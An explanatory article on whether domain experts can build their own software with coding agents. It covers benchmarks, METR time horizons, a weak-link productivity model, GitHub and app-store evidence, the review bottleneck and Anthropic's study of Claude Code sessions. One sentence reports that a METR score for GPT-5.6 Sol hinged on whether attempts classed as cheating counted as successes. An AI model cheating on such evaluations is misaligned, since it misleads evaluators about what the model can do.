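# AI-assisted coding: tool-building by domain experts, and the limits set by design, user experience and maintenance

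## What coding agents do and what a software team does

AI-assisted coding means having an AI system write some or all of a program from instructions in ordinary language. The most capable of these systems, coding agents, read a project, write and edit its files, run the code and tests, and revise their work over many steps. Someone who cannot program can now describe a small application and often have it running within an hour. Domain experts, such as nurses, lawyers and facilities managers, know the work a tool is for but have no training as programmers. Coding agents have revived an old hope that these experts could build their own tools without a software team. How far they can do so depends on what a software team does besides writing code.

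### From a wish to a working tool

The manager of a small clinic who draws up the staff rota by hand every month might want a program to do it. A software team, the people who together specify, design, write, test, release and maintain software, would begin with a specification, which is a statement of what the program must do, for whom, and what counts as correct. It would cover how many nurses a Saturday needs, whether an early shift may follow a late one, and what should happen when someone calls in sick at six in the morning. The manager knows these things but has probably never written most of them down.

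The next stage is architecture, the structural choices that are hard to reverse. The rota could live in a file on one laptop or in a database that all staff can reach, and if it records why people are absent, someone must decide who may read that. Then a programmer writes the code. A designer works on the interface and the user experience, which is how well people can understand the tool and use it for what they need. For example, a nurse checking a phone on the bus needs to find tomorrow's shift without scrolling through the whole month. Verification checks that the software does what it should, including in cases its builder did not try, such as a contract that changes from full-time to part-time halfway through March. Release makes the tool available to users, which requires a server to run it on and accounts to log in with. Maintenance then continues for as long as anyone uses the tool,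 and includes repairs, updates, security fixes and new features. In practice the stages overlap, since writing the code tends to expose questions that the specification did not cover.

How much of this work the clinic needs depends on who will rely on the program. If only the manager uses it, it is a personal tool. The manager will notice an odd-looking rota, fix it by hand, and go back to paper if the program breaks. Once thirty nurses look up their shifts in it, it is shared software, and its mistakes affect people who never saw how it works. It also holds other people's data, and someone has to take responsibility when it fails, even on a Sunday. Much of the disagreement about domain experts arises because some people have personal tools in mind and others are thinking of shared software.

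### How a coding agent works

Coding tools differ in how much they do before a person looks at the result. Autocomplete proposes the rest of a line or block, so it helps only people who already write code. Chat assistants return code that the user has to put in the right place and run. An interactive agent edits the files and runs the program itself, but it works in short turns while a person watches, approves commands and redirects it. An autonomous agent takes a whole task and works until it finishes or reaches a limit. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), a review of 266 academic and practitioner sources, traces the same progression from completion to chat to agents. The last two kinds are often one product with different settings. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) examines one large open-source project whose instruction files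 tell agents to consult a human only about licensing, publishing or secrets such as passwords.

An agent is a language model plus a harness, a program that gives the model tools and carries out the actions it chooses. Suppose the clinic manager asks for the rota tool. The harness sends the request to the model along with a list of available tools. The model replies with an action, such as listing the files in the folder. The harness performs the action and adds the output to the model's next input. The model then writes a file, runs the program, receives an error message, changes a line and runs the program again. Many agents also open the finished application in a browser and click through it. This loop ends when the model marks the work as finished or runs out of time.

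Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, has published records of such loops from its benchmark, *Vibe Code Bench*. The models had more than thirty tools but mostly used four: file editing, the command line, the browser and database queries. Fourteen model configurations from 2025 and early 2026 used between 56 and 264 actions on the same task, building a small social-media site. The weaker models got stuck installing components or connecting parts of the application, and some kept changing files until time ran out, without producing anything that worked. Others stopped with plenty of turns left. The better models tested the application before finishing.

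Such testing can miss a misread request, because the agent checks its work against its own reading. If it takes "no double nights" to rule out two nights in one week when the manager meant two in a row, both the program and the test will contain the mistake, and the test will pass.

### Vibe coding

In February 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for programming in which the user forgets that the code exists. The user prompts, tries the result, describes what is wrong and prompts again. The term has since spread to almost any programming with AI. Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su (2026) note in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* that Google Cloud's documentation describes two variants, a "pure" one and one in which the user understands and refines the code. Siddeeq and colleagues define vibe coding at minimum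 as a person stating intent in natural language and a model generating and revising the code. In their stricter form, the person also skips line-by-line review and accepts the output mainly on how it behaves. Vibe coding here means the strict form, since a domain expert who cannot read code has no other option.

Thorgeirsson and colleagues point out that the method suits applications with screens and buttons because a user can judge these by looking, even though they take a long time to build by hand. The manager can see at once that a Saturday is empty, but looking at the screen doesn't reveal that anyone who edits the web address can open a colleague's sick notes.

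### Two measures of what agents can do

Vibe Code Bench comes close to the clinic manager's situation. Each task describes a web application in less than a page of non-technical language, and the model has up to five hours or 1,000 turns to build it. A second AI agent then opens the finished application in a browser and runs 20 to 60 tests, each made up of small steps such as logging in or submitting a form. The application passes a test if at least 90 per cent of the steps succeed. Its score is the share of tests it passes, and the model's score is the average over all applications.

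On 11 November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led the table with 93.77 per cent, at about $22 and 41 minutes a run. GPT-5, from the summer of 2025, scores 20 per cent on the same version of the test. Good results have also become cheap. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 87.73 per cent for 58 cents. Malo and colleagues archived the table in October and found that nine selected recent models scored between 86 and 92 per cent.

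These percentages are averages over tests and don't show how many applications work completely. A score of 93.77 leaves about one test in sixteen failing, or between one and four broken functions in an application with 20 to 60 tests. The failures are also uneven, and even the leading model produced a few applications with low pass rates. More importantly, professionals had finished the specification and part of the groundwork for release before the agent began, and nobody has done this for the clinic manager. Product managers and software engineers reviewed every description to make sure that it was clear and feasible, and Vals AI supplied working login, database, payment and email services with the keys already in place. Malo and colleagues add that the benchmark doesn't measure security, integration with other systems or continued operation.

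The other measure is the task horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of a set of more than a hundred tasks, largely in software, and records how long they take. It then has an agent attempt each task six times and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. That length is the time a human would need, and agents usually finish much faster. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

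Malo and colleagues calculate that the horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023, or grown roughly sevenfold a year, from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 17.4 hours for a model released in April 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. At 80 per cent success, the same model's horizon is only 3.1 hours, which is the more relevant figure for someone who needs a tool to work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published by METR on 20 November 2026, gives new measurements on longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can manage tasks of about a human working week, with task length doubling every 3.6 months.

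The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Estimates can also depend on how cheating is scored. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result was 11.3 hours if attempts it classed as cheating counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

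For domain experts, though, the main limit is the choice of tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check, and METR itself calls them much cleaner than most paid work. The November update included some messier tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Making a rota that the night staff will accept is closer to this kind of task than to the clean kind. The writer Ramez Naam compared estimates extrapolated from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that at 80 per cent success the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times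 Google's. The estimates come from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight, but the direction agrees with METR's own warnings.

### Earlier attempts to do without programmers

The hope that non-programmers could write software is nearly as old as commercial computing. COBOL, a business language from around 1960, was meant to be "an English language programming system designed for non-professional programmers" (quoted by Thorgeirsson and colleagues). Its statements read somewhat like English, but writing them still meant working out every case in advance, and COBOL became a language for professionals.

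In *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982), the consultant James Martin argued that computers were multiplying much faster than people who could program them, so users would have to build many applications themselves, with query languages, report generators and similar tools. Part of this came true, mostly through spreadsheets, which few people thought of as programming. A spreadsheet formula is a small program, and since VisiCalc appeared in 1979, millions of accountants, scientists and office managers have written formulas without asking a software team.

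They have also made many mistakes. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected audits of spreadsheets in real use and found errors in close to nine out of ten. Only a few per cent of formulas were wrong, but the chance of at least one error grows with the number of formulas. If each formula independently has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, a sheet with 100 formulas has an 87 per cent chance of containing an error. Spreadsheets therefore support both sides of the argument, because domain experts built their own tools on an enormous scale and to great benefit, but nobody verified most of them.

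Low-code platforms, which the research firm Forrester named as a category in 2014, replaced much of the coding with forms, diagrams and ready-made components. They let office staff set up databases and user accounts, but only within what each platform's components could do. Coding agents write ordinary code, which removes most of those limits but also some of the protections that the platform's maker had built in.

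In the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, offered an explanation of why such tools keep helping less than people expect. Brooks divided the difficulties of software into two kinds. Accidental difficulty comes from the way software is made, including awkward languages, slow machines and the labour of turning a design into code. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself, with all the rules, exceptions and outside constraints that a program has to capture however it is written. For the clinic, the syntax of a database query is an accidental difficulty, while the changing rest periods in the nurses' contracts are an essential one.

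If accidental difficulty takes up a share *a* of the total effort, a tool that removes all of it makes the work 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. A tenfold gain needs *a* to be nine tenths, and Brooks thought that better languages had already brought it well below that. Coding agents are a harder test of this argument than any earlier tool, partly because they also help with the essential difficulty, for example by asking the manager whether an early shift may follow a late one.

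### The two positions

Companies that sell AI coding tools make a confident case for tool-building by domain experts. Thorgeirsson and colleagues cite Replit, an AI coding platform. In a blog post on vibe coding, Replit tells readers that they no longer need to "learn programming languages and syntax", and its chief executive has claimed that 75 per cent of its users never write a line of code. That figure describes how people work on Replit but doesn't show what happens to the things they make.

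Malo and colleagues argue more cautiously that a customer often understands the task, owns the data, knows how to check an answer, and needs only a fraction of what a commercial product does. A firm that uses a professional image editor for cropping, removing backgrounds and exporting files could replace it with a tool that does only those jobs. They expect narrow, self-contained tools to become worth building first, and large, regulated or deeply integrated systems much later, if at all. They also cite a physicist who supervised a coding agent and caught an invalid physical calculation in code that had passed its numerical tests. A programmer who didn't know the physics could easily have missed the error.

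On the other side, Brooks remains the best-known advocate of the view that deciding what to build is the hardest part of software. Applied to agents, this view implies that writing code is no longer the bottleneck, the stage that limits total output. An essay in the newsletter Codevalid describes three obstacles. First, knowing a field is different from specifying how data should flow and what should happen when something fails. Second, complexity compounds, so by the tenth feature a change to user profiles may break payments, and a builder who doesn't understand the whole system cannot work out why. Third, somebody still has to deploy the finished program, monitor it and keep its data secure. The essay's evidence is that no wave of financial planners and urban planners has begun publishing software. This evidence is weak, because a planner who builds a tool for private use has no reason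 to publish it, and Malo and colleagues warn that public records miss such tools.

Both sides accept that agents have made code cheap, but they disagree about the other costs of software. Malo and colleagues divide the cost of building into implementation, verification, migration from the old system, hosting, maintenance and the expected cost of failure. They leave open whether better agents reduce verification, maintenance and failure costs as well as implementation costs. They also describe a direct test, which they have not yet carried out. They would set the job and the standard of acceptance before the agent starts, then record all the human time and later upkeep. The tool would count as viable only if it met the standard for less than it would cost to buy one.

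A manager's personal rota tool that works is only slight evidence against the bottleneck view, because a personal tool can skip most of the stages where the bottleneck is supposed to be. Shared software would be much stronger evidence if a domain expert built it and colleagues still relied on it a year later, after the shift rules had changed, without an engineer's help. The bottleneck view would be more plausible if the amount of new code kept rising while the number of programs people use and the amount of software organisations buy stayed roughly the same.

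## Why faster coding does not speed up the whole process equally

If a coding agent writes the clinic's rota program in an hour instead of three weeks, the nurses don't necessarily get it three weeks sooner, because specification, testing and release still take time. Extra code can't replace that work, which becomes the bottleneck. Economists call this the weak-link argument, and it can be stated precisely. Several studies from 2026 roughly test it, although they follow professional programmers rather than domain experts.

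### The weak-link model

The usual way to write the argument down is a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

Y = [aX^r + (1 − a)H^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s

X is the amount of code, H is the human work at the other stages, and Y is the finished software. Each is measured relative to its level before the agent was introduced, so all three start at 1. The weight *a* is between 0 and 1, and at the starting point, 1 per cent more code gives *a* per cent more output. The elasticity of substitution, *s*, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and *r* is *s* converted into an exponent. With a high *s*, plentiful code makes up for scarce testing. As *s* approaches zero, each input becomes nearly useless without the other, and output approaches the smaller of the two.

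Suppose the weights are equal (*a* = 0.5) and *s* is 0.25, which makes *r* equal to −3. If an agent multiplies code output by 2.8 while the human work stays the same, X^r is about 0.046 and H^r is 1. Their average is 0.523, and raising that to the power −1/3 gives a Y of 1.24, or 24 per cent more software. With unlimited code, X^r falls to zero and Y rises only to 1.26. If code output is multiplied by 2.8 and the human stage doubles as well, Y rises to about 2.27.

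The ceiling on output gains depends heavily on *s*. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) calculate in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* that, at equal weights, unlimited code can raise output by at most 26 per cent if *s* is 0.25, 100 per cent if it is 0.5 and 700 per cent if it is 0.75. There is no ceiling if *s* is 1 or more.

The first two results also assume that people work no more at the other stages than before. In practice, a programmer who used to spend half the week writing code can spend those hours on testing, which is one way to get the doubled H. The 1/(1 − *a*) calculation that follows from Brooks's essay assumes that all the time saved goes into the remaining work. Demirer and colleagues hold later effort constant because the full problem has no neat solution, and they call this a significant simplification.

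The same formula gives a much larger gain for someone who cannot program. Suppose the clinic manager could write only a twentieth as much code as a programmer (X = 0.05) but is just as good at everything else. The manager's output is then about 0.06. An agent that raises X to 2.8 increases that output to 1.24, roughly a twentyfold gain, while the programmer with the same agent gained 24 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the reason for the difference is general: coding limited the manager's output much more than the programmer's. Further improvements in coding can raise the manager's output only to the same ceiling of 1.26, or to a lower one if the manager is worse than a software team at architecture and verification.

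### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues tested the model on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. GitHub stores a project's code in a repository. A commit is one recorded change to that code, a pull request is a proposed change awaiting review, and a release is a numbered version issued to users. These units range from small pieces of work to software that users can install, so the researchers could see how far along that range the gains from AI extended.

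They used an event study, which lines people up by the date of some event and compares what they did before and after. The event was a developer's first use of a tool. They dated it from Microsoft's confidential records of its Copilot products and from traces in public code, such as the instruction file that Claude Code reads when it starts. They matched each adopter with a developer of similar recent activity who had made a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They went back a year because many apparent non-users in 2025 were probably using AI in private. They then divided each person's weekly output by that person's own earlier average and subtracted the match's change from the adopter's. For the autonomous agents, they counted the agents' own output, which had been zero before.

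The table gives the results for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, as percentage increases.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 17.3 times |
| Files touched | 51 | 187 | 52 | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 | 1.5 times |
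| Releases | 10 | 20 | not estimated | 1.3 times |

The last column gives the paper's main result, which is that commits rise by 180 per cent but projects by only 50 per cent and releases by 30 per cent. Each total is a sum across its row. The autocomplete users adopted in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so the paper did not follow one group of people through all three steps. The release total includes nothing for autonomous agents, because they cannot issue releases themselves.

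The release figures are the least reliable in the table. Most developers rarely release anything, and the calculation could include only those who had done so in the weeks before adoption, about 2,800 of some 17,000 Claude Code adopters. Releases rose by 29 per cent in that group. For GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex, the estimates were 1.3 and 0.2 per cent, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. Agents also write wordier code than people do, which inflates the line counts at the other end of the table. Even without the top two rows, most of the gain disappears between commits and releases.

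To estimate the elasticity from this table, Demirer and colleagues treated each row as the X of the row below it and looked for the values of *a* and *s* that best reproduced the autocomplete column. They used autocomplete because it helps only with writing lines. The best fit was a weight of 0.75 and an elasticity of 0.25. The fitted model predicts gains of about 54, 30, 19, 13 and 9 per cent from files down to releases, against the measured 51, 36, 11, 14 and 10. The match is good, but the model has two adjustable numbers fitted to five data points, and it assumes the same elasticity at every stage. Demirer and colleagues call the result suggestive. The 0.25 measures how well more output from one stage substitutes for effort at the next, and it was estimated for a tool from 2022.

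### Whether the tools caused the gains

People often take up a new tool just as a busy stretch of work begins, so the tool can get credit for activity it didn't cause. Demirer and colleagues tested for this bias by running the same analysis on products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro, a paid account with no AI features at the time, were more active at first, but the effect didn't last. Adopters of Docker, which packages software so that it runs the same way on any machine, settled at 23 per cent more commits. Docker may itself make people more productive, so the researchers treat 23 per cent as an upper limit on the bias. The 109 per cent gain for interactive agents is far above that limit. The 36 per cent gain for autocomplete is much closer to it, but field experiments that assigned autocomplete at random had already found a gain of about 26 per cent.

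Adopters and their matches also showed parallel trends before adoption. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect was fairly steady for months, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. That timing makes a burst of personal enthusiasm an unlikely explanation.

Interactive agents raised commits by 217 per cent in the quarter of developers with the fewest commits, compared with 62 per cent in the busiest quarter. The weak-link model predicts a larger percentage gain for people who produce little code, but the least active group started from only 0.4 commits a week, so its gain was less than one extra commit a week.

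### More apps, but no more use

A release can still go unused, so Demirer and colleagues also counted new applications in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions in the Chrome Web Store rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by 2026. After a long decline, new apps on Google Play reached a low of about 42,000 a month in January 2025, then recovered modestly to 60,000. New applications on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

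Total use of each month's new apps over their first three months stayed roughly level on Apple's and Google's phone stores and kept falling on Chrome's store, as it had before agents. Use was measured by ratings on Apple's store and by downloads on the other two. The study had no such figures for SourceForge. A growing share of new apps attracted almost no users. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79 to 86 per cent on Apple's store, and the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent on Chrome's.

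Two explanations fit these numbers, and the data cannot distinguish between them. The additional apps may be poor because their makers skipped the testing and polishing that turn working code into something people want. Or they may be as good as earlier apps but hard to find, since people's attention and the top places in search results don't increase with the number of apps. The records also cover barely a year of the agent period, which is too short to show whether people are just slow to discover the new apps.

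The marketplace evidence is weaker than it looks when applied to domain experts. Demirer and colleagues argue that if the new apps suited particular users better, more of them would at least pass the ten-rating mark, and so they rule out this benefit. But a rota app that served one clinic's thirty nurses perfectly might never collect ten ratings, and it would count as a failure. More likely, it would never enter a store. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data leave out internal software, which organisations make for their own use, and most tools by domain experts would be in this category.

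The GitHub sample has the same gap. It included only people with a record of commits from at least eleven weeks before they adopted the tool, a rule meant to exclude those who had opened an account only to experiment. The study also left out vibe-coding platforms such as Replit and Lovable, because these mainly serve people who are not developers. It therefore provides good evidence about how much programmers gain from faster coding, but almost none about people who previously could not code.

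### How much faster programmers have become

All of this assumes that AI speeds up coding, which was in doubt as recently as 2025. In a trial early that year, METR recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, had them list 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. Most of them used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, according to IBM's *Does AI really make coding faster?*. The tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers believed that AI had saved them time, and on average they overestimated its effect by 40 percentage points. People still cite the slowdown, but it was measured with tools that are now almost two years old, on projects that the participants knew very well.

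METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The raw results, published in February 2026, suggest a speed-up. With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time for the ten developers who had returned from the earlier trial and 4 per cent less for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR considers neither figure reliable. It thinks the true speed-up has grown since the earlier trial and is probably larger than these figures, because the people and tasks that would show it best were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. The trial paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the earlier one. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. Others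 ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

An outside analysis supports the suspicion about missing tasks. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, TFD (2026) found a speed-up of 6 per cent overall but 12 per cent on tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI, the kind they were holding back.

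METR has since tried cheaper methods. In its survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates for the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2 times as high, depending on the question's wording. METR attributes the gap partly to people choosing different work. For example, a researcher may now build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken far too long but may not matter much to the project. Given the 40-point error in the earlier trial, even the lower figures could be too high, and METR's own staff, who know about that error, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also had a language model read 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its staff and estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats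 as a loose upper bound on the real gain.

*Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) uses company records, which don't depend on anyone's memory or willingness to give up AI, to study Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI in early 2026. Engineers who took up either tool merged about 24 per cent more pull requests into the main code than forecast from colleagues who used neither. The gain lasted throughout the four-month study. The three researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, and they note that a merged pull request is not the same as the value it delivers. Merging is also only an intermediate step between writing code and releasing it.

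### The queue for review

When code arrives faster than people can read it, work piles up at review. The clearest case is a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers through April 2026, when the average active developer was making 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025. The researchers attribute a gain of about 1.5 times to each developer's own adoption and use of AI. The rest affected all developers at once, and the researchers can't say how much of it AI caused. The gain was 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, while in older ones it was 12 per cent and not statistically significant.

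The number of pull requests at this company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew only by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to review. The company coped by handing much of the reviewing to AI, and the share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. The share that any human looked at fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from 39 to 21 per cent.

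Other companies seem to have got less out of their extra code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events from 718 firms and found that gains in coding did not fully translate into finished output. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent more changes back. According to Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), firms wrote about 30 per cent more lines but did not complete significantly more of the tasks in their tracking systems. Requests for changes per pull request nearly doubled, although pull requests had not grown. This suggests that the problem is partly the quality of the drafts, which hiring more reviewers would not fix. A November 2026 version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 720,542 engineers, with data up to August. Woodruff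 (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, takes it as further support for the view that review is the limit.

### Whether the bottleneck is temporary

Agents are also moving into review, testing and release, so many people expect the bottleneck to fade. In the formula, AI would then raise H as well as X, and the example above shows how much difference that makes. Demirer and colleagues offer some of the best evidence for this view. If interactive agents only wrote lines of code, the model fitted to autocomplete would predict about 20 per cent more pull requests and 9 per cent more releases. The measured gains were 65 and 20 per cent, so the agents must already have been helping at later stages. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving to later stages and that the gap between code and finished software may narrow.

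Reorganising work could narrow the gap further, even without better models. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer tells Eastwood that today's workflows date from before AI. Demirer recommends smaller teams and more people at the end of the process, where projects are merged, released and maintained.

The company that He and colleagues studied has let AI take over some of its code review. Reverts, which are changes that undo an earlier change, did not become more common, and developers did not have to make many repairs after their AI-written changes. This is evidence that AI can do part of the reviewing. However, reverts capture only mistakes that someone notices soon and chooses to undo, so they miss hidden defects and the gradual buildup of code that is hard to change, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

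Automated review has not yet eased the load on the people who use it, either. Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026) reports on a survey by Microsoft researchers of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Developers said that AI made their reviews faster and better, but those who used it found it no easier to keep up with pull requests than those who didn't. The people with the longest queues may have been the first to turn to AI, in which case the comparison hides a benefit. AI may also be handling the small points while the questions that need a colleague's judgement increase.

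Agents are most likely to clear the bottleneck in work they can check themselves, such as whether the rota program still runs after a change. They are less likely to clear it where the delay comes from other people, such as night staff who have to accept a rota or strangers who have to notice a new app.

The clinic manager who builds a tool alone does not have to wait for a colleague to review and approve pull requests. This removes the delay that these studies measure, but it also leaves the code unreviewed unless the manager or the agent can do the reviewer's job.

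## How well people without programming training build with coding agents

For the clinic manager, the important questions are whether someone without programming training can build a working tool with an agent at all, and how much the lack of training gets in the way. Early research on AI and coding skill doesn't answer them, because its participants, too, could already program.

Studies of programmers disagree about whether less experienced developers benefit more from AI. In the field experiments by Cui, Demirer and colleagues, which found a gain of about 26 per cent from autocomplete, less experienced developers gained more. Daniotti et al. (2026), published in *Science*, found larger gains among senior developers. They trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in Python code on GitHub up to the end of 2024, then compared the output of about 100,000 US developers at different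 levels of AI use. At the average level of AI use, senior developers made 6.2 per cent more commits. Early-career developers showed no significant gain, although newcomers to GitHub used AI for more of their code than the most experienced developers did (37 against 27 per cent). However, these early-career developers were already programmers, and the tools of the time were mainly autocomplete and chat assistants.

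Early research on vibe coding also lacked evidence about non-programmers. *Vibe coding* (2025), an analysis of videos of people using the method, concludes that programming expertise is essential to success, but none of the videos showed a non-programmer. Better evidence came in 2026 from a very large set of usage records and a small laboratory study.

### Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions

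Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise*, published in June 2026, covers about 400,000 interactive sessions that some 235,000 people held with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to classify each transcript. They saw totals over many users rather than individual transcripts, and they did not interview anyone.

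The model inferred each user's occupation from the vocabulary, the names and structure of the files, and documents such as legal filings or clinical data. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence that the user had a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to flag missing clauses in contracts counts as a lawyer. The model could infer an occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions.

Occupation is an imperfect guide to training, however. Many scientists and financial analysts write code at work, but they count here as people outside software. A programmer who builds tools for a law firm might also be classified as a lawyer because the transcript contains mostly legal documents. Both errors would make people without training look more successful than they are.

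The model rated expertise separately, on a five-point scale from novice to expert, and only for the task at hand. It based the rating on how precisely the user framed instructions, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user corrected the agent more often than the agent corrected the user. Anthropic's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the unusual month-end case it gets wrong. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner at that task.

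Finally, the model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as done, but only 20 per cent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. This division suits domain experts because most of the decisions left to them require no programming. But some choices that look like execution, such as who can open the sick notes, are architectural, and the clinic manager may never learn that there was a choice.

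Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical instruction from an expert set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Most of this difference seems to come from what experts work on. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the expertise scale came with 9 per cent more actions and 13 per cent more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with more than two times and five times before the adjustment.

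### What "verified success" measures

Anthropic's strictest measure is verified success. A session counts only if the model classifies the person's goal as achieved and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as a commit or pull request that matches the work, passing tests, or explicit confirmation from the user. The table gives the main results as percentages of sessions. The expertise figures exclude sessions without a clear goal and adjust for differences in the work and the user.

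| Sessions | Users | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code-producing sessions | Software occupations | 34 | 89 |
| Code-producing sessions | Other occupations | 29 | 88 |
| All sessions | Novices at the task | 15 | 77 |
| All sessions | Intermediate or above | 28–33 | 91–92 |
| Sessions that ran into trouble | Novices at the task | 4 | 60 |
| Sessions that ran into trouble | Experts at the task | 15 | 80–81 |

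The strict standard gives a success rate of 29 per cent, but some of the other sessions may also have succeeded. If a clinic manager gets a working rota and closes the window without comment, the session misses the standard unless the agent has run tests or saved a commit. People outside software probably use commits less, so the measure may understate how well they do.

The measure requires strong evidence, but software that meets it can still be wrong. The agent may have misread the request and written tests that repeat the mistake, and a user can thank it for a program that adds up the hours incorrectly. Business users in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) struggled to evaluate AI-written data analyses even when the flaws weren't technical. The transcript also ends before anyone relies on the result, and Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot tell whether people later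 used the code or threw it away.

A session also involves much less work than building a tool. It typically has about four exchanges, and its goal may be to fix one fault or understand one file. The clinic's rota program would probably take many sessions, and the study doesn't follow projects across sessions.

Within those limits, success rates differed little between occupations. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of the software group, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers' experience of delegating may help them work with agents, but also that managers may just be more likely to confirm when they get what they asked for. Over the seven months, success rates rose in both software and other occupations while the five-point gap between them stayed about the same, so better models seem to have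 helped both groups about equally. The comparison appears not to adjust for task difficulty, so it could understate software engineers' advantage if they bring harder tasks.

Expertise at the task mattered more than occupation. Novices reached verified success about half as often as everyone else, while intermediates did almost as well as experts. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the others. These figures may understate experts' ability to recover, because their troubled sessions tended to involve more valuable and probably harder work. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of the domain is enough to get most of the benefit.

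But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so the two ratings are not independent. A user who asks the agent to run tests looks more expert, and passing tests count as evidence of success. When a session goes badly, the agent may also correct the user more often, which lowers the expertise rating. This overlap could explain part of the gap between 15 and 28 per cent. The looser measure of success doesn't require hard evidence such as passing tests, so tests affect it less, and novices still trail by about 14 points.

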